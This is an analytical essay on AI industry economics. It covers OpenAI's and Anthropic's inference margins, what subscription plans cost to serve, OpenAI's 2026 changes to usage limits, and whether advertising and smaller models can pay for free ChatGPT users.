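In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from audited results that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its service, reportedly fell from 40% to 33% in 2025. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both companies' margins were lower than they had predicted. A 33% margin on OpenAI's audited revenue means that it spent about $8.8 billion on providing its service. Without that cost, it would still have lost about $12 billion, which is more than half of its operating loss.

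OpenAI has far more free users than Anthropic, about 900 million in July 2026 according to Fireside Alpha (2026), a newsletter that summarised a SemiAnalysis discussion. 许 describes the cost of serving them as a drag on OpenAI's overall margin. If OpenAI's 33% margin already includes that cost, its margin on paying customers is considerably higher than 33%. If not, the $4.3 billion left after direct costs also had to cover free users, and may not have been enough.

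OpenAI's revenue used to come mostly from consumers, but businesses reportedly began supplying more than half of it during 2026. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later, according to You and Bye. It reportedly stalled at about $50 billion in November 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026, though its way of counting cloud sales exaggerates its lead over OpenAI.

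OpenAI's consumer revenue could have grown quickly even if consumers' share of its total revenue fell. If consumers supplied 70% of revenue when it was $13 billion a year and 45% when it was $50 billion, their annual spending would have risen about two and a half times, from about $9 billion to $22.5 billion. Business spending would have risen from about $4 billion to $27.5 billion.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

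The large technology companies disclose much less about the economics of their AI models, because those models are part of bigger businesses. Google reports consumer subscriptions in the same segment as search advertising, and Gemini sales to businesses in a cloud segment that also includes ordinary server rentals. Microsoft reports its Copilot products in different segments. Meta groups its assistant with Facebook and Instagram, which make their money from advertising. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an inference margin for any of these companies.

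These companies can also afford to lose money on consumer AI for a long time. Google has profits from search and makes its own AI chips, which Sacra notes can help make inference cheaper. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. If Anthropic or OpenAI found consumers too expensive to serve and cut back, they would leave those consumers to competitors that have other reasons to want them.

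Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and its main supplier of computing, also earns money from OpenAI's spending. It received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on providing its service in 2025.

### Do AI companies lose money on every query?

The claim is wrong about Anthropic's paying customers in 2026. At an 85% margin, they pay more than six times what their computing costs. The claim would have been fair about the company in 2024. OpenAI's reported 33% margin means its revenue also exceeded its direct costs in 2025, though by much less.

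Anthropic's subscribers as a group must have been profitable to serve in the first half of 2026. Subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion, while serving all paying customers, including businesses on metered billing, cost about $2.4 billion, or at most $3.0 billion on Downing's estimate. Subscription fees would therefore have covered the whole cost even if metered customers had used no computing. Since metered customers plainly used a lot, subscribers were probably very profitable to serve. At OpenAI, the average could still combine a loss on subscriptions with a profit on metered business customers.

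Some subscribers may still cost far more than they pay, and business seats may be more profitable than personal plans. Free users also cost more than they pay, since they pay nothing. Answering one short question costs very little, but the total can be large when hundreds of millions of free users each ask many questions.

Several sceptics make claims that are compatible with Anthropic earning a high margin on inference. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) states that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving, and that private lenders fund the difference. The cheapest sellers could well be in a price war while Anthropic charges several times its costs. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treats the 85% margin as an answer to doubts about the industry. That seems right for Anthropic's inference, but it goes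 too far if applied to every AI company or to Anthropic's business as a whole.

### What the sceptics still have right

The main reason not to take comfort from an 85% margin is that training is a recurring expense. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers switch to new models so quickly that a company that stopped training would soon have little to sell. It therefore makes sense for investors to treat training as a running cost, and on that basis Anthropic has only just started to break even.

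Training costs are a bad reason to drop consumers. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $10 worth of computing. If the company drops that subscriber, it loses $20 in revenue and saves $10 in computing, while its training bill stays the same. The higher that bill, the more the company needs customers who pay more than their inference cost. This argument no longer holds when capacity is scarce and the same computing could serve a business or train the next model.

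Sceptics also argue that the AI companies' computing is artificially cheap. Google is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers, as Microsoft is for OpenAI, so the price of computing may partly reflect what the supplier hopes to gain from its shares. SemiAnalysis had praised Anthropic for turning about 40 cents of each additional dollar of revenue into operating profit. But in the third quarter, when Anthropic had to buy computing at short notice, it kept less than ten cents of each dollar of revenue added since the second quarter, even excluding the donation charge.

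If computing cost twice as much, an 85% margin on inference would fall to 70%, and if it cost three times as much, to 55%. Computing would have to cost nearly seven times as much before Anthropic lost money on its average paying customer. OpenAI had much less room in 2025, when a rise of about 50% in its direct costs would have eliminated its 33% margin.

Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing over the next two decades. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70% of the value of its seven main deals is non-cancellable. If demand falls short, these commitments could bankrupt the company. Even then, it would have reason to keep serving consumers, because serving almost any paying user is better than leaving chips idle.

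### Why business revenue grew faster

OpenAI's falling margin in 2025 is the best evidence that the cost of serving consumers drove the shift in revenue toward enterprise. A company that keeps less of each dollar of revenue and serves hundreds of millions of users for free has good reason to look for customers who pay for what they use.

The timing of the acceleration in revenue suggests that coding agents caused it, and You and Bye attribute it to agents crossing a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic already got 83% of its 2025 revenue from metered use, so it had no large consumer business to move away from, yet its revenue grew even faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a fixed group of existing customers spent nine times as much as a year before. The measure excludes people on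 personal plans, who pay a flat fee.

Consumer numbers and spending both grew, whereas one or the other would probably have fallen if the cost of serving consumers had been the main cause of the shift toward enterprise. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and Anthropic's subscription revenue for the first nine months of that year was almost nine times its total for all of 2025. Business use also grew, from a lower base at OpenAI and with a new product that could use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens per employee.

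Companies' choices about what to build matter as well as demand. According to 极客公园, Anthropic organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business use, and its prospectus leaves out the number of people who use Claude each day or month. The higher prices businesses pay are reason enough for these choices, even if every consumer is profitable. In the prospectus, Anthropic also says that individuals bring Claude into their workplaces, and warns that rivals with stronger consumer products could take away this route to business customers. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep serving individuals well, or at least those who might influence what their employers buy.

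It is unclear how long business demand will keep growing at this rate. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is approaching saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to weaker models and tougher competition, and expects growth to pick up again. Lorica raises a longer-term concern that programmers may be unusual customers. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may want more of it, but an insurer that can process claims faster does not get more claims to process. If other office work is like claims processing, AI companies may have more computing capacity than businesses want to buy, and consumers would be the obvious buyers for the rest.

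## Do subscriptions cover what consumers use?

Subscription fees probably cover the average consumer's use. A $20 monthly fee covers the computing for roughly $80 to $130 of tokens at API prices, or several thousand short chats. People who run agents for much of the day can cost the AI company several times their fee. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly changed how much of that use they allowed and what they charged for it.

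### Running every plan to its limit

The best evidence on heavy use comes from a test that SemiAnalysis published in June 2026. The firm bought every paid tier from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long, agent-style coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly usage cap. It then priced those tokens at standard API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. The rule of thumb had been that a $200 plan allowed about $2,000 of use a month. SemiAnalysis found that the $200 ChatGPT plan, Pro 20x, allowed up to about $14,000, and the $200 Claude plan, Max 20x, about $8,000.

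SemiAnalysis also estimated the utilisation at which each plan stops making money. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports break-even points of about 20% for Anthropic's $20 and $100 plans and 10% for its $200 plan. OpenAI's are lower, at 11.4% for its two cheaper plans and 5.7% for its $200 plan. A subscriber who used 10% of what the $200 ChatGPT plan allows would therefore cost OpenAI more than $200 a month.

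### Why $14,000 of use is not a $14,000 loss

The $14,000 is a retail value. To get from there to a loss, one needs to know what share of the API price OpenAI spends on computing, and the break-even points show what SemiAnalysis assumed. If F is the monthly fee, V the API value of using the whole allowance, and c the cost of serving as a share of the API price, then

break-even utilisation = F / (c × V).

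For the ChatGPT plan, c = 200 / (0.057 × 14,000), or about 25%. For the Claude plan, c = 200 / (0.10 × 8,000), which is also 25%. The Business Engineer confirms that SemiAnalysis assumed a 75% margin on API sales. On that assumption, a subscriber who used the plan's full allowance would cost OpenAI $3,500 a month, or Anthropic $2,000. After the $200 fee, the losses would be $3,300 and $1,800, equivalent to the margins of −1,650% and −900% in SemiAnalysis's chart.

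In June, nobody outside the companies knew whether the 75% margin was right. DSHR's Blog (2026) noted that the test's figures do not show the actual cost of generating the tokens, and a margin below 75% would mean larger losses. Anthropic's prospectus has since suggested a higher margin. At the 85% that SemiAnalysis now estimates for the company, the full $8,000 of use would cost $1,200 to serve, and the $200 plan would break even at about 17% utilisation.

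The table compares the two assumptions. SemiAnalysis reported the break-even points in the fourth column and the API values of the two $200 plans. The other API values and the last column are calculated from those figures.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Full use at API prices | Break-even if serving costs 25% of the API price | Break-even if it costs 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | 20% | 33% |
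| Claude Max 5x | $100 | about $2,000 | 20% | 33% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | about $8,000 | 10% | 17% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | about $3,500 | 11.4% | 19% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | about $14,000 | 5.7% | 9.5% |

The $200 plans break even sooner because they offer four times the allowance of the $100 plans for twice the price.

Computing probably costs Anthropic less than 15% of its API price. The 85% margin is a share of what customers paid, and subscribers pay less per token than the API price, so the cost must be a smaller share of the API price than of revenue. For OpenAI, the cost may well be more than 15% of the API price, since its reported margin in 2025 was only 33% across the whole business. If computing took half of OpenAI's API price, full use of the $200 plan would cost $7,000, and the plan would break even at just under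 3% of full use.

The dollar ceilings also depend on list prices. Anthropic later cut its price for cached tokens, which make up most of an agent's input, by 75%, so repeating the test today could give a figure well below $8,000 for the same amount of computing.

### Who pays for the heavy users

Whether a plan breaks even depends on its average subscriber's use, but individual use can vary widely. Willison's bill gives an idea of the upper end. Willison used $2,180 in tokens at API prices, $1,199.79 on Anthropic's $100 plan and $980.37 on OpenAI's. A $100 plan breaks even at $400 of use if serving costs 25% of the API price, and at $667 if it costs 15%. Willison was well past both thresholds on each plan, despite claiming to be only a "moderately heavy user". The two companies together probably lost between $127 and $345 over those thirty days, far less than the $1,980 gap between the API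 value and the fees.

Flat-rate plans can absorb such losses if they have enough light users. Suppose 100 people subscribe to the $200 Claude plan, and each would cost Anthropic $1,200 at full use. Ninety of them use 5% of their allowance and cost $60 each. The other ten use 80% and cost $960 each. Anthropic takes in $20,000 and spends $15,000, so it makes $5,000 even though it loses $760 on every heavy user.

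Gyms and unlimited data plans work the same way, but a gym member can only spend so many hours on a treadmill, while an AI subscriber can run several agents at once and leave them on overnight.

There are three ways for the $5,000 to disappear:

- The plan may attract more heavy users, because they get the best deal. If twenty of the hundred are heavy users instead of ten, the cost rises to $24,000 and Anthropic loses $4,000.
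- Light users may notice that they are overpaying. Those who use 5% of the $200 plan would fit easily into the $100 plan, which has a quarter of the allowance. If all ninety switched, revenue would fall to $11,000 while the cost stayed at $15,000.
- Light users may start using agents. If the ninety went from 5% to 10%, the total cost would be $20,400, slightly more than the fees.

The last of these is probably the most important in practice. TechSpot reports that agent systems can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. A person who only chats has to read the answers and type the next question, which keeps usage low even without a cap, and agents remove that limit.

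These agents are also spreading quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) reported that Codex had three million weekly users in early April. Constantin's *A new renaissance of creativity* (2026) reported that by late September, more than 35 million people a week were using either Codex or ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks. The second count includes an additional product, so the nearly twelvefold increase overstates Codex's own growth. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the time, and only about 3% of them used these agents in a given week. Average utilisation therefore has a lot of room to rise.

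Most subscribers stay far below their limits, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic's subscription fees more than covered the cost of serving subscribers in the first half of 2026, so their average use must have been below the break-even point, even counting people like Willison.

### OpenAI's year of changing limits

In early 2026, OpenAI made heavy use cheaper. On April 9 it introduced a $100 plan between the $20 Plus plan and the $200 Pro plan, with five times the Codex allowance of Plus and the same models as the $200 plan. Until May 31 it doubled the new plan's allowance to ten times that of Plus. The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits* reported that the $200 plan had received a similar temporary boost since February, which OpenAI had never explicitly documented.

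Subscribers could hardly have worked out how much use they were buying. VentureBeat listed limits of 20 to 100 GPT-5.4 messages every five hours on Plus, and 200 to 1,000 on the $100 plan during the promotion. The ranges are wide because one message can take far more computing than another.

In August, OpenAI restored a five-hour limit on Codex and Work for Plus subscribers, who for several weeks had only a weekly cap. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan were exempt. Plus subscribers who reach either limit can wait or buy credits, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. In remarks quoted by the technology site tbreak, Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for both products, said the limit evens out the load on OpenAI's computing and stops casual users from accidentally using up a week's allowance in one sitting.

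In September, demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's capacity, and on September 10 the company stopped selling new $200 Pro subscriptions. OpenAI said these subscriptions put the most strain on its systems and that pausing them would affect the fewest people. Existing subscribers kept their plans, and the cheaper plans and the API stayed open. The shortage occurred even though OpenAI had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

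The $200 plan went back on sale on September 30 at the same price, but with roughly half the allowance measured in API dollars. OpenAI also launched a $500 plan with its fastest service, Ultrafast, and announced that existing $200 subscribers would drop to the lower allowance after October 29. Their weekly messages to GPT-6 Pro, a stronger version of the model, would also halve, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *OpenAI上调ChatGPTPro等订阅额度，部分套餐翻倍并叫停200美元Pro降额计划* (2026). The report's title indicates that OpenAI raised allowances and cancelled the planned cut.

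OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* justified the lower allowance by citing "our increasingly efficient models". Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, reported a similar argument from Sottiaux, who said that each dollar of allowance went further because OpenAI had just cut its API prices. Whether this holds depends on which model a subscriber uses. The price per token halved between GPT-5.6 Sol and November's GPT-6.2 Sol, so half the dollars bought the same number of tokens. But the price of the new GPT-6 Astra had not fallen, so people who had subscribed for the strongest model would have got half as much of it.

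The cut to existing subscriptions never took effect. On October 29, after a backlash, Sottiaux announced that the $200 plan would keep its higher allowance, and OpenAI raised the others. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, interpreted the announcement as doubling the allowance on all three Pro plans. According to OpenAI's more precise help page, allowances doubled on the $100 and $500 plans, but on the $200 plan only subscribers with the reduced allowance had theirs doubled, which restored the old level.

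OpenAI does not publish these allowances in tokens, but they can be expressed as multiples of the Plus allowance. The final figure for the $100 plan is inferred from the doubling.

| Plan | Monthly price | Summer 2026 | Planned after October 29 | Actual, since October 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pro 100 | $100 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Pro 200 | $200 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | not on sale | undisclosed | double the earlier amount |

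The current plans are more generous to heavy users than the ones SemiAnalysis tested. The $100 plan now has ten times the Plus allowance for five times the price. Its full allowance would be worth about $7,000 at June's API prices. On SemiAnalysis's assumption, the plan would break even at 5.7%, as low as the $200 plan.

OpenAI also still offers extra limits for dots, its agents that run in the background all day, and counts their use separately from the normal allowance. It would be unlikely to do this if it were mainly worried about high utilisation, unless it thought winning customers was worth the loss.

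OpenAI charges heavy users most for speed. Ultrafast with GPT-6 Astra uses up the allowance at eight times the standard rate, and once the allowance is gone, it uses credits at six times the standard rate. A subscriber paying $500 who leaves it on can therefore run out quickly and then pay for each additional task, much as a business does.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic nearly went further and removed Claude Fable 5, then its newest high-end model, from its subscription plans after June 22. Subscribers would have had to buy usage credits to keep using it, unless Anthropic found enough capacity to leave it in the plans. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, so any given dollar limit would have covered half as many tokens.

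Anthropic proposed taking its most expensive model out of flat-rate pricing for everyone, and Tom's Guide lists the Team and Enterprise plans among those affected. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model before the deadline, so it is unknown whether the company would have gone through with the plan. By November, its personal plans included the newer Fable 5.2.

Anthropic has otherwise relied on weekly caps and, as Epoch AI noted, on smaller quotas at peak hours. Smaller peak-hour quotas can help with a chip shortage by moving requests to the night, when they may use capacity that would otherwise be idle. They are less useful for dealing with subscribers who cost too much over a month, because those subscribers can run their agents at night instead.

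Competition limits how far any one company can tighten its plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI halves its Pro price to $100 for heavy Codex users* described OpenAI's new tier in April as undercutting Anthropic and Google, although Anthropic already had a $100 plan. Google has cut the price of its cheapest plan to $4.99. A heavy user who hits a new limit at one company can take the same work to another, and the three companies differ in how much they need to make money on subscriptions.

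### A retreat from consumers, or a higher price for heavy use?

Most of these changes sort consumers by how much they use, which is different from pushing them out. OpenAI now sells personal plans at $20, $100, $200 and $500, plus extra credits, so somebody who wants ten times as much can usually pay for it. This makes personal plans more like business contracts, with a fixed fee for ordinary use and metered charges beyond that. For Pro subscribers, the terms improved over the year.

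A shortage of computing explains OpenAI's September pause better than the cost of serving subscribers does. The pause is the best evidence of a retreat from consumers, because OpenAI stopped selling its $200 personal plan to new subscribers while still selling tokens to businesses through the API. But it lasted less than three weeks, and newcomers could still buy the $100 plan. If OpenAI had been trying to stop losing money on $200 subscribers, it would have had little reason to resume sales, and even less to restore the full allowance a month later. Albergotti (2026) also links the new tiers to a shortage of computing in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*.

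OpenAI's reversal fits part of a prediction SemiAnalysis made in June. According to The Business Engineer, SemiAnalysis expected that AI companies would not dare to cut allowances openly, because the anger would outweigh the savings, and would instead leave new models and features out of subscriptions. It thought Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos, might be available only through the API. The prediction that new models and features would be left out has not come true at OpenAI so far. *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists GPT-6 Astra in the $20 plan, in Work and Codex, and GPT-6 Pro in the $100 and business plans.

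Subscribers paying $20 are the consumers most likely to have lost ground in 2026. In August, OpenAI restored a five-hour cap for them but not for Pro subscribers. In October, their price and weekly allowance stayed the same, while the $100 plan went from five times their allowance to ten. They may still get more done each month than they did a year ago because tokens are cheaper.

Falling costs should also make heavy use easier to cover. If serving a given model became five times cheaper, about the drop the MIT group found in a year, the break-even point of the $200 Claude plan would rise from 17% to 83% for the same number of tokens. Almost no subscribers would then be unprofitable on that model. The saving would last only while subscribers were content with that model, and the demand for GPT-6 Astra in September suggests that the heaviest users switch to a new model as soon as they can.

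## Can advertising and cheaper models pay for free users?

Advertising can probably pay for ordinary chat if most answers come from a small or mid-priced model. It can't pay for a frontier model that reasons at length before every answer, which would cost more per person than even Meta earns from advertising.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in December 2026 and about 100 million paying subscribers. Roughly one user in twelve therefore pays (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), which leaves about 1.1 billion who don't. The number of payers has not necessarily doubled since February, when OpenAI announced 50 million, because the earlier figure covered only consumers and the new one includes business plans (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). The total number of users may also be too high, because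 people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*). If so, the cost and advertising revenue per real person are both higher than the reported total implies, by the same proportion.

### What a free user costs

No AI company publishes the inference cost of a free user, so it has to be estimated from the number of messages, the tokens in each and the cost of a token. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, reported that about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or 1,340 a year. Free users presumably send fewer than subscribers do.

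Suppose each message involves 2,000 tokens of input, including the earlier conversation, and 400 tokens of answer. Suppose also that the model is GPT-6.2 Sol, and that serving it costs a quarter of the API price, as SemiAnalysis assumed for OpenAI. The yearly cost is then

1,340 × (2,000 × $2 + 400 × $10) / 1,000,000 × 0.25 ≈ $2.70.

The table repeats the calculation for other kinds of service. Both the token counts and the small model's price, set at a tenth of Sol's, are assumptions.

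| What the free user gets | Input / output tokens per message | Cost per message | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, short answers | 2,000 / 400 | 0.02 cents | $0.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, short answers | 2,000 / 400 | 0.2 cents | $2.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, long inputs and answers | 8,000 / 1,000 | 0.65 cents | $8.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, reasoning before every answer | 2,000 / 5,000 | 1.35 cents | $18 |
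| GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning before every answer | 2,000 / 5,000 | 5.4 cents | $72 |

Serving 1.1 billion people would cost about $3 billion a year based on the second row and about $80 billion based on the last, which is more than OpenAI's revenue. Images, voice and web searches would add to these costs, and caching would reduce them. If serving costs half of OpenAI's API price rather than a quarter, every figure doubles.

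OpenAI's total inference spending gives a rough check on the cost of a free user. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference during the roughly four months in late 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so the annual rate was about $15 per user. That spending also covers subscribers and businesses using the API, who use far more than their share, so the average free user must have cost well under $15 a year.

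OpenAI's accounts don't settle the matter. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's cost of revenue rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. That is less than the $8.8 billion implied by OpenAI's reported 33% margin, so the two figures must use different definitions of direct costs. Cost of revenue also less than tripled in 2025, although The Decoder reported that inference costs quadrupled. OpenAI may record part of the cost of free users outside cost of revenue, as Anthropic does.

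### How ChatGPT came to carry advertisements

In May 2024, Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI and said combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" (Digital Applied, 2026). By late 2025, OpenAI was planning an advertising service, but it delayed the work because Google's Gemini had overtaken it on benchmarks and Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). In *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook*, Olson (2026) attributes the change of mind about ads to financial pressure, since OpenAI had used up about $8 billion of cash in 2025.

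The ads started in the United States on February 9, 2026, for people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. They are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI chooses them using the current conversation and, depending on the country and settings, the user's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising does not influence answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. According to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026), users under 18 see no ads, and none appear near health, mental health or political topics. OpenAI therefore earns no advertising revenue from a long conversation about an illness, although it costs as much to serve as one on any other topic.

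OpenAI's advertising revenue grew quickly. The run rate passed $100 million less than two months after launch, with more than 600 advertisers, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. By August 31 it had reached $1 billion, a level Google's advertising business took roughly four years to reach, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*. OpenAI then had tens of thousands of advertisers and sold ads in more than 40 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives 89 countries for August, possibly because OpenAI was opening self-service sales in several regions on August 31. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30.

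The $3 billion probably overstates a normal month, because retailers advertise most heavily around that day. Some advertisers also doubt that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* noted that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, several agencies had complained of poor results. OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales were three times what it spent on ads, but a single example chosen by OpenAI is weak evidence of how well the ads work on average.

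OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios (2026). OpenAI will almost certainly miss the 2026 figure, unless it meant a run rate. If its advertising run rate rose steadily between the announced points and stayed at $3 billion through December, 2026 revenue would be a little under $0.9 billion. An older internal projection of $1 billion, which Doolpa reported in March, looks much closer to the likely total.

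To grow from $3 billion to $100 billion in four years, OpenAI would have to multiply its revenue by 2.4 every year. The media-buying company WPP Media projects that all advertising in generative AI will reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030, so OpenAI would have to capture the entire market, including Google's share, to meet its target.

### What advertising earns per user

| Company and period | Advertising revenue | Users | Revenue per user per year |
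|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $1 billion run rate | about 1 billion | $1 |
| OpenAI, before the holidays | $2 billion run rate | 1.1 billion | $1.80 |
| OpenAI, after Cyber Monday | $3 billion run rate | 1.1 billion | $2.70 |
| OpenAI, 2030 targets | $100 billion | 2.75 billion | $36 |
| Google Search, 2025 | about $225 billion | about 5 billion | $45 |
| Meta, 2025 | about $196 billion | about 3.6 billion | $55 |

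The comparison is rough. Meta counts people who use its apps daily, while OpenAI counts weekly users. Google doesn't publish the number of people who use Search, so the table uses the approximate number of internet users outside China. The revenue figures for Google and Meta cover search and social media, because neither company discloses what its assistant earns.

OpenAI's advertising before the holidays would have covered about two thirds of the $2.70 cost of short answers from Sol, and all of the cost of a small model. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so it is too rough to show that free users are now just short of profitable. But the gap for ordinary chat is small enough for OpenAI to close, whereas even Meta's revenue per person would not cover the $72 cost of frontier reasoning.

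*Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) uses an advertising price of $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents per view. One view would pay for about twelve short answers from Sol, or less than half of one answer from Astra after long reasoning. But although about 85% of OpenAI's free and Go users were eligible to see ads in March, fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. OpenAI could show more ads, at the risk of driving people to competitors. More views would not necessarily raise revenue, since most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or results.

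A user's location may affect advertising revenue as much as the number of ads shown. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada and less than $6 in Asia. An answer costs OpenAI about the same wherever the user lives. A company that relied on advertising would therefore have reason to offer better free models in rich countries, so access would differ by country rather than by whether the user is a business.

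### A cheap plan with advertisements

Go is OpenAI's other way of earning money from people who won't pay $20 a month. The company launched it in India in August 2025 and brought it to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month. An American subscriber pays $96 a year, about as much as 35 free users bring in at the December advertising rate. Even a subscriber who sent ten times as many messages as the average user would cost OpenAI $27 a year to serve, on the Sol estimate.

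The subscription fee therefore brings in nearly all the revenue, at least at the American price, and the advertisements add a few dollars. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI has promised to always offer a plan without ads but has not ruled out adding them to other paid plans.

### Making free use cheaper

Using a smaller model saves the most money. In the table above, it cuts the cost by 90%, while no plausible change in advertising would raise revenue tenfold in a year. Message limits also reduce the cost of heavy users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, people on the free plan could send ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" version that cost OpenAI less to run.

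A router automatically sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasons first. If it works well, the company pays for reasoning only where it improves the answer. But a router can also raise costs, as OpenAI's did by using reasoning for people who had never chosen a reasoning model. Altman reported that after GPT-5 launched, the share of free users who used reasoning on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%.

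If these percentages also applied to messages, going from 1% to 7% would raise the average cost of a free message from 0.21 to 0.28 cents, or by about a third, at the costs in the table. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had removed the router for free and Go users, who would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select reasoning themselves. According to Wired's source, the router had also reduced the number of daily users, apparently because people disliked waiting. Cost and user preference thus both favored removing the router, and it isn't possible to tell which was decisive.

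A model on the user's phone or laptop costs the AI company nothing per answer, because the user supplies the chip and the electricity. Apple's on-device model has about three billion parameters, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at four bits each. Google puts a small model, Gemini Nano, on its Pixel phones. These models can summarise a message or suggest a reply, but a large model like Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes, far more memory than any phone has. On-device models can take over some of the easiest requests, which were already the cheapest to serve.

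Free users should still get better models every year. The MIT group found that the cost of a given ability falls roughly fivefold in a year. If that continues, the $18 for reasoning with Sol would drop to less than $4 in a year, and advertising might then cover a service that only subscribers can use heavily today.

### Do consumers want frontier models?

Perhaps companies give free users weaker models because most people don't need anything better. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, and that most conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Only about 4% of messages were about programming. A frontier model may not write a recipe or a polite email much better than a weaker model does.

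Altman's figures seem to support this. Fewer than 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day, and even among people paying $20 a month, only 7% did. These subscribers had already paid for access, so the price of a message cannot explain why most of them didn't use the models. They may not have known what the options were for, though. OpenAI's menu at the time listed models by names such as o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and users who never opened it hadn't really decided against reasoning models.

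The router gave people reasoning without asking them to choose it, which should have made it a better test of whether they value quality, but daily use reportedly suffered. This is stronger evidence that users dislike waiting than that they don't care about quality. A fair test would offer stronger answers at the same speed, and OpenAI has not published one.

Consumers do notice some differences between models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for subscribers within days. But they mostly missed its warmth, and they preferred an older model to the new frontier one. The "code red" is better evidence that ability matters. Altman delayed a new source of revenue, which suggests he thought ChatGPT's users would notice if Gemini was stronger, although he may have worried as much about reputation and business customers.

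Most messages probably gain little from a frontier model, but a few gain a lot. Somebody who mostly asks for recipes may one day need to understand a lease or a diagnosis, and may not be able to tell that the weaker model's answer is wrong. Serving those few messages well costs less because they are rare. If one message in fifty went to Astra with long reasoning, a free user would get such an answer about every two weeks, at an extra cost to OpenAI of $1.40 a year. Across 1.1 billion people this would cost about $1.5 billion a year, a large sum but a small part of OpenAI's spending. If consumers seldom need the best model, cost is a weak reason to withhold it from them entirely.

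### Why Google and Meta might be more generous

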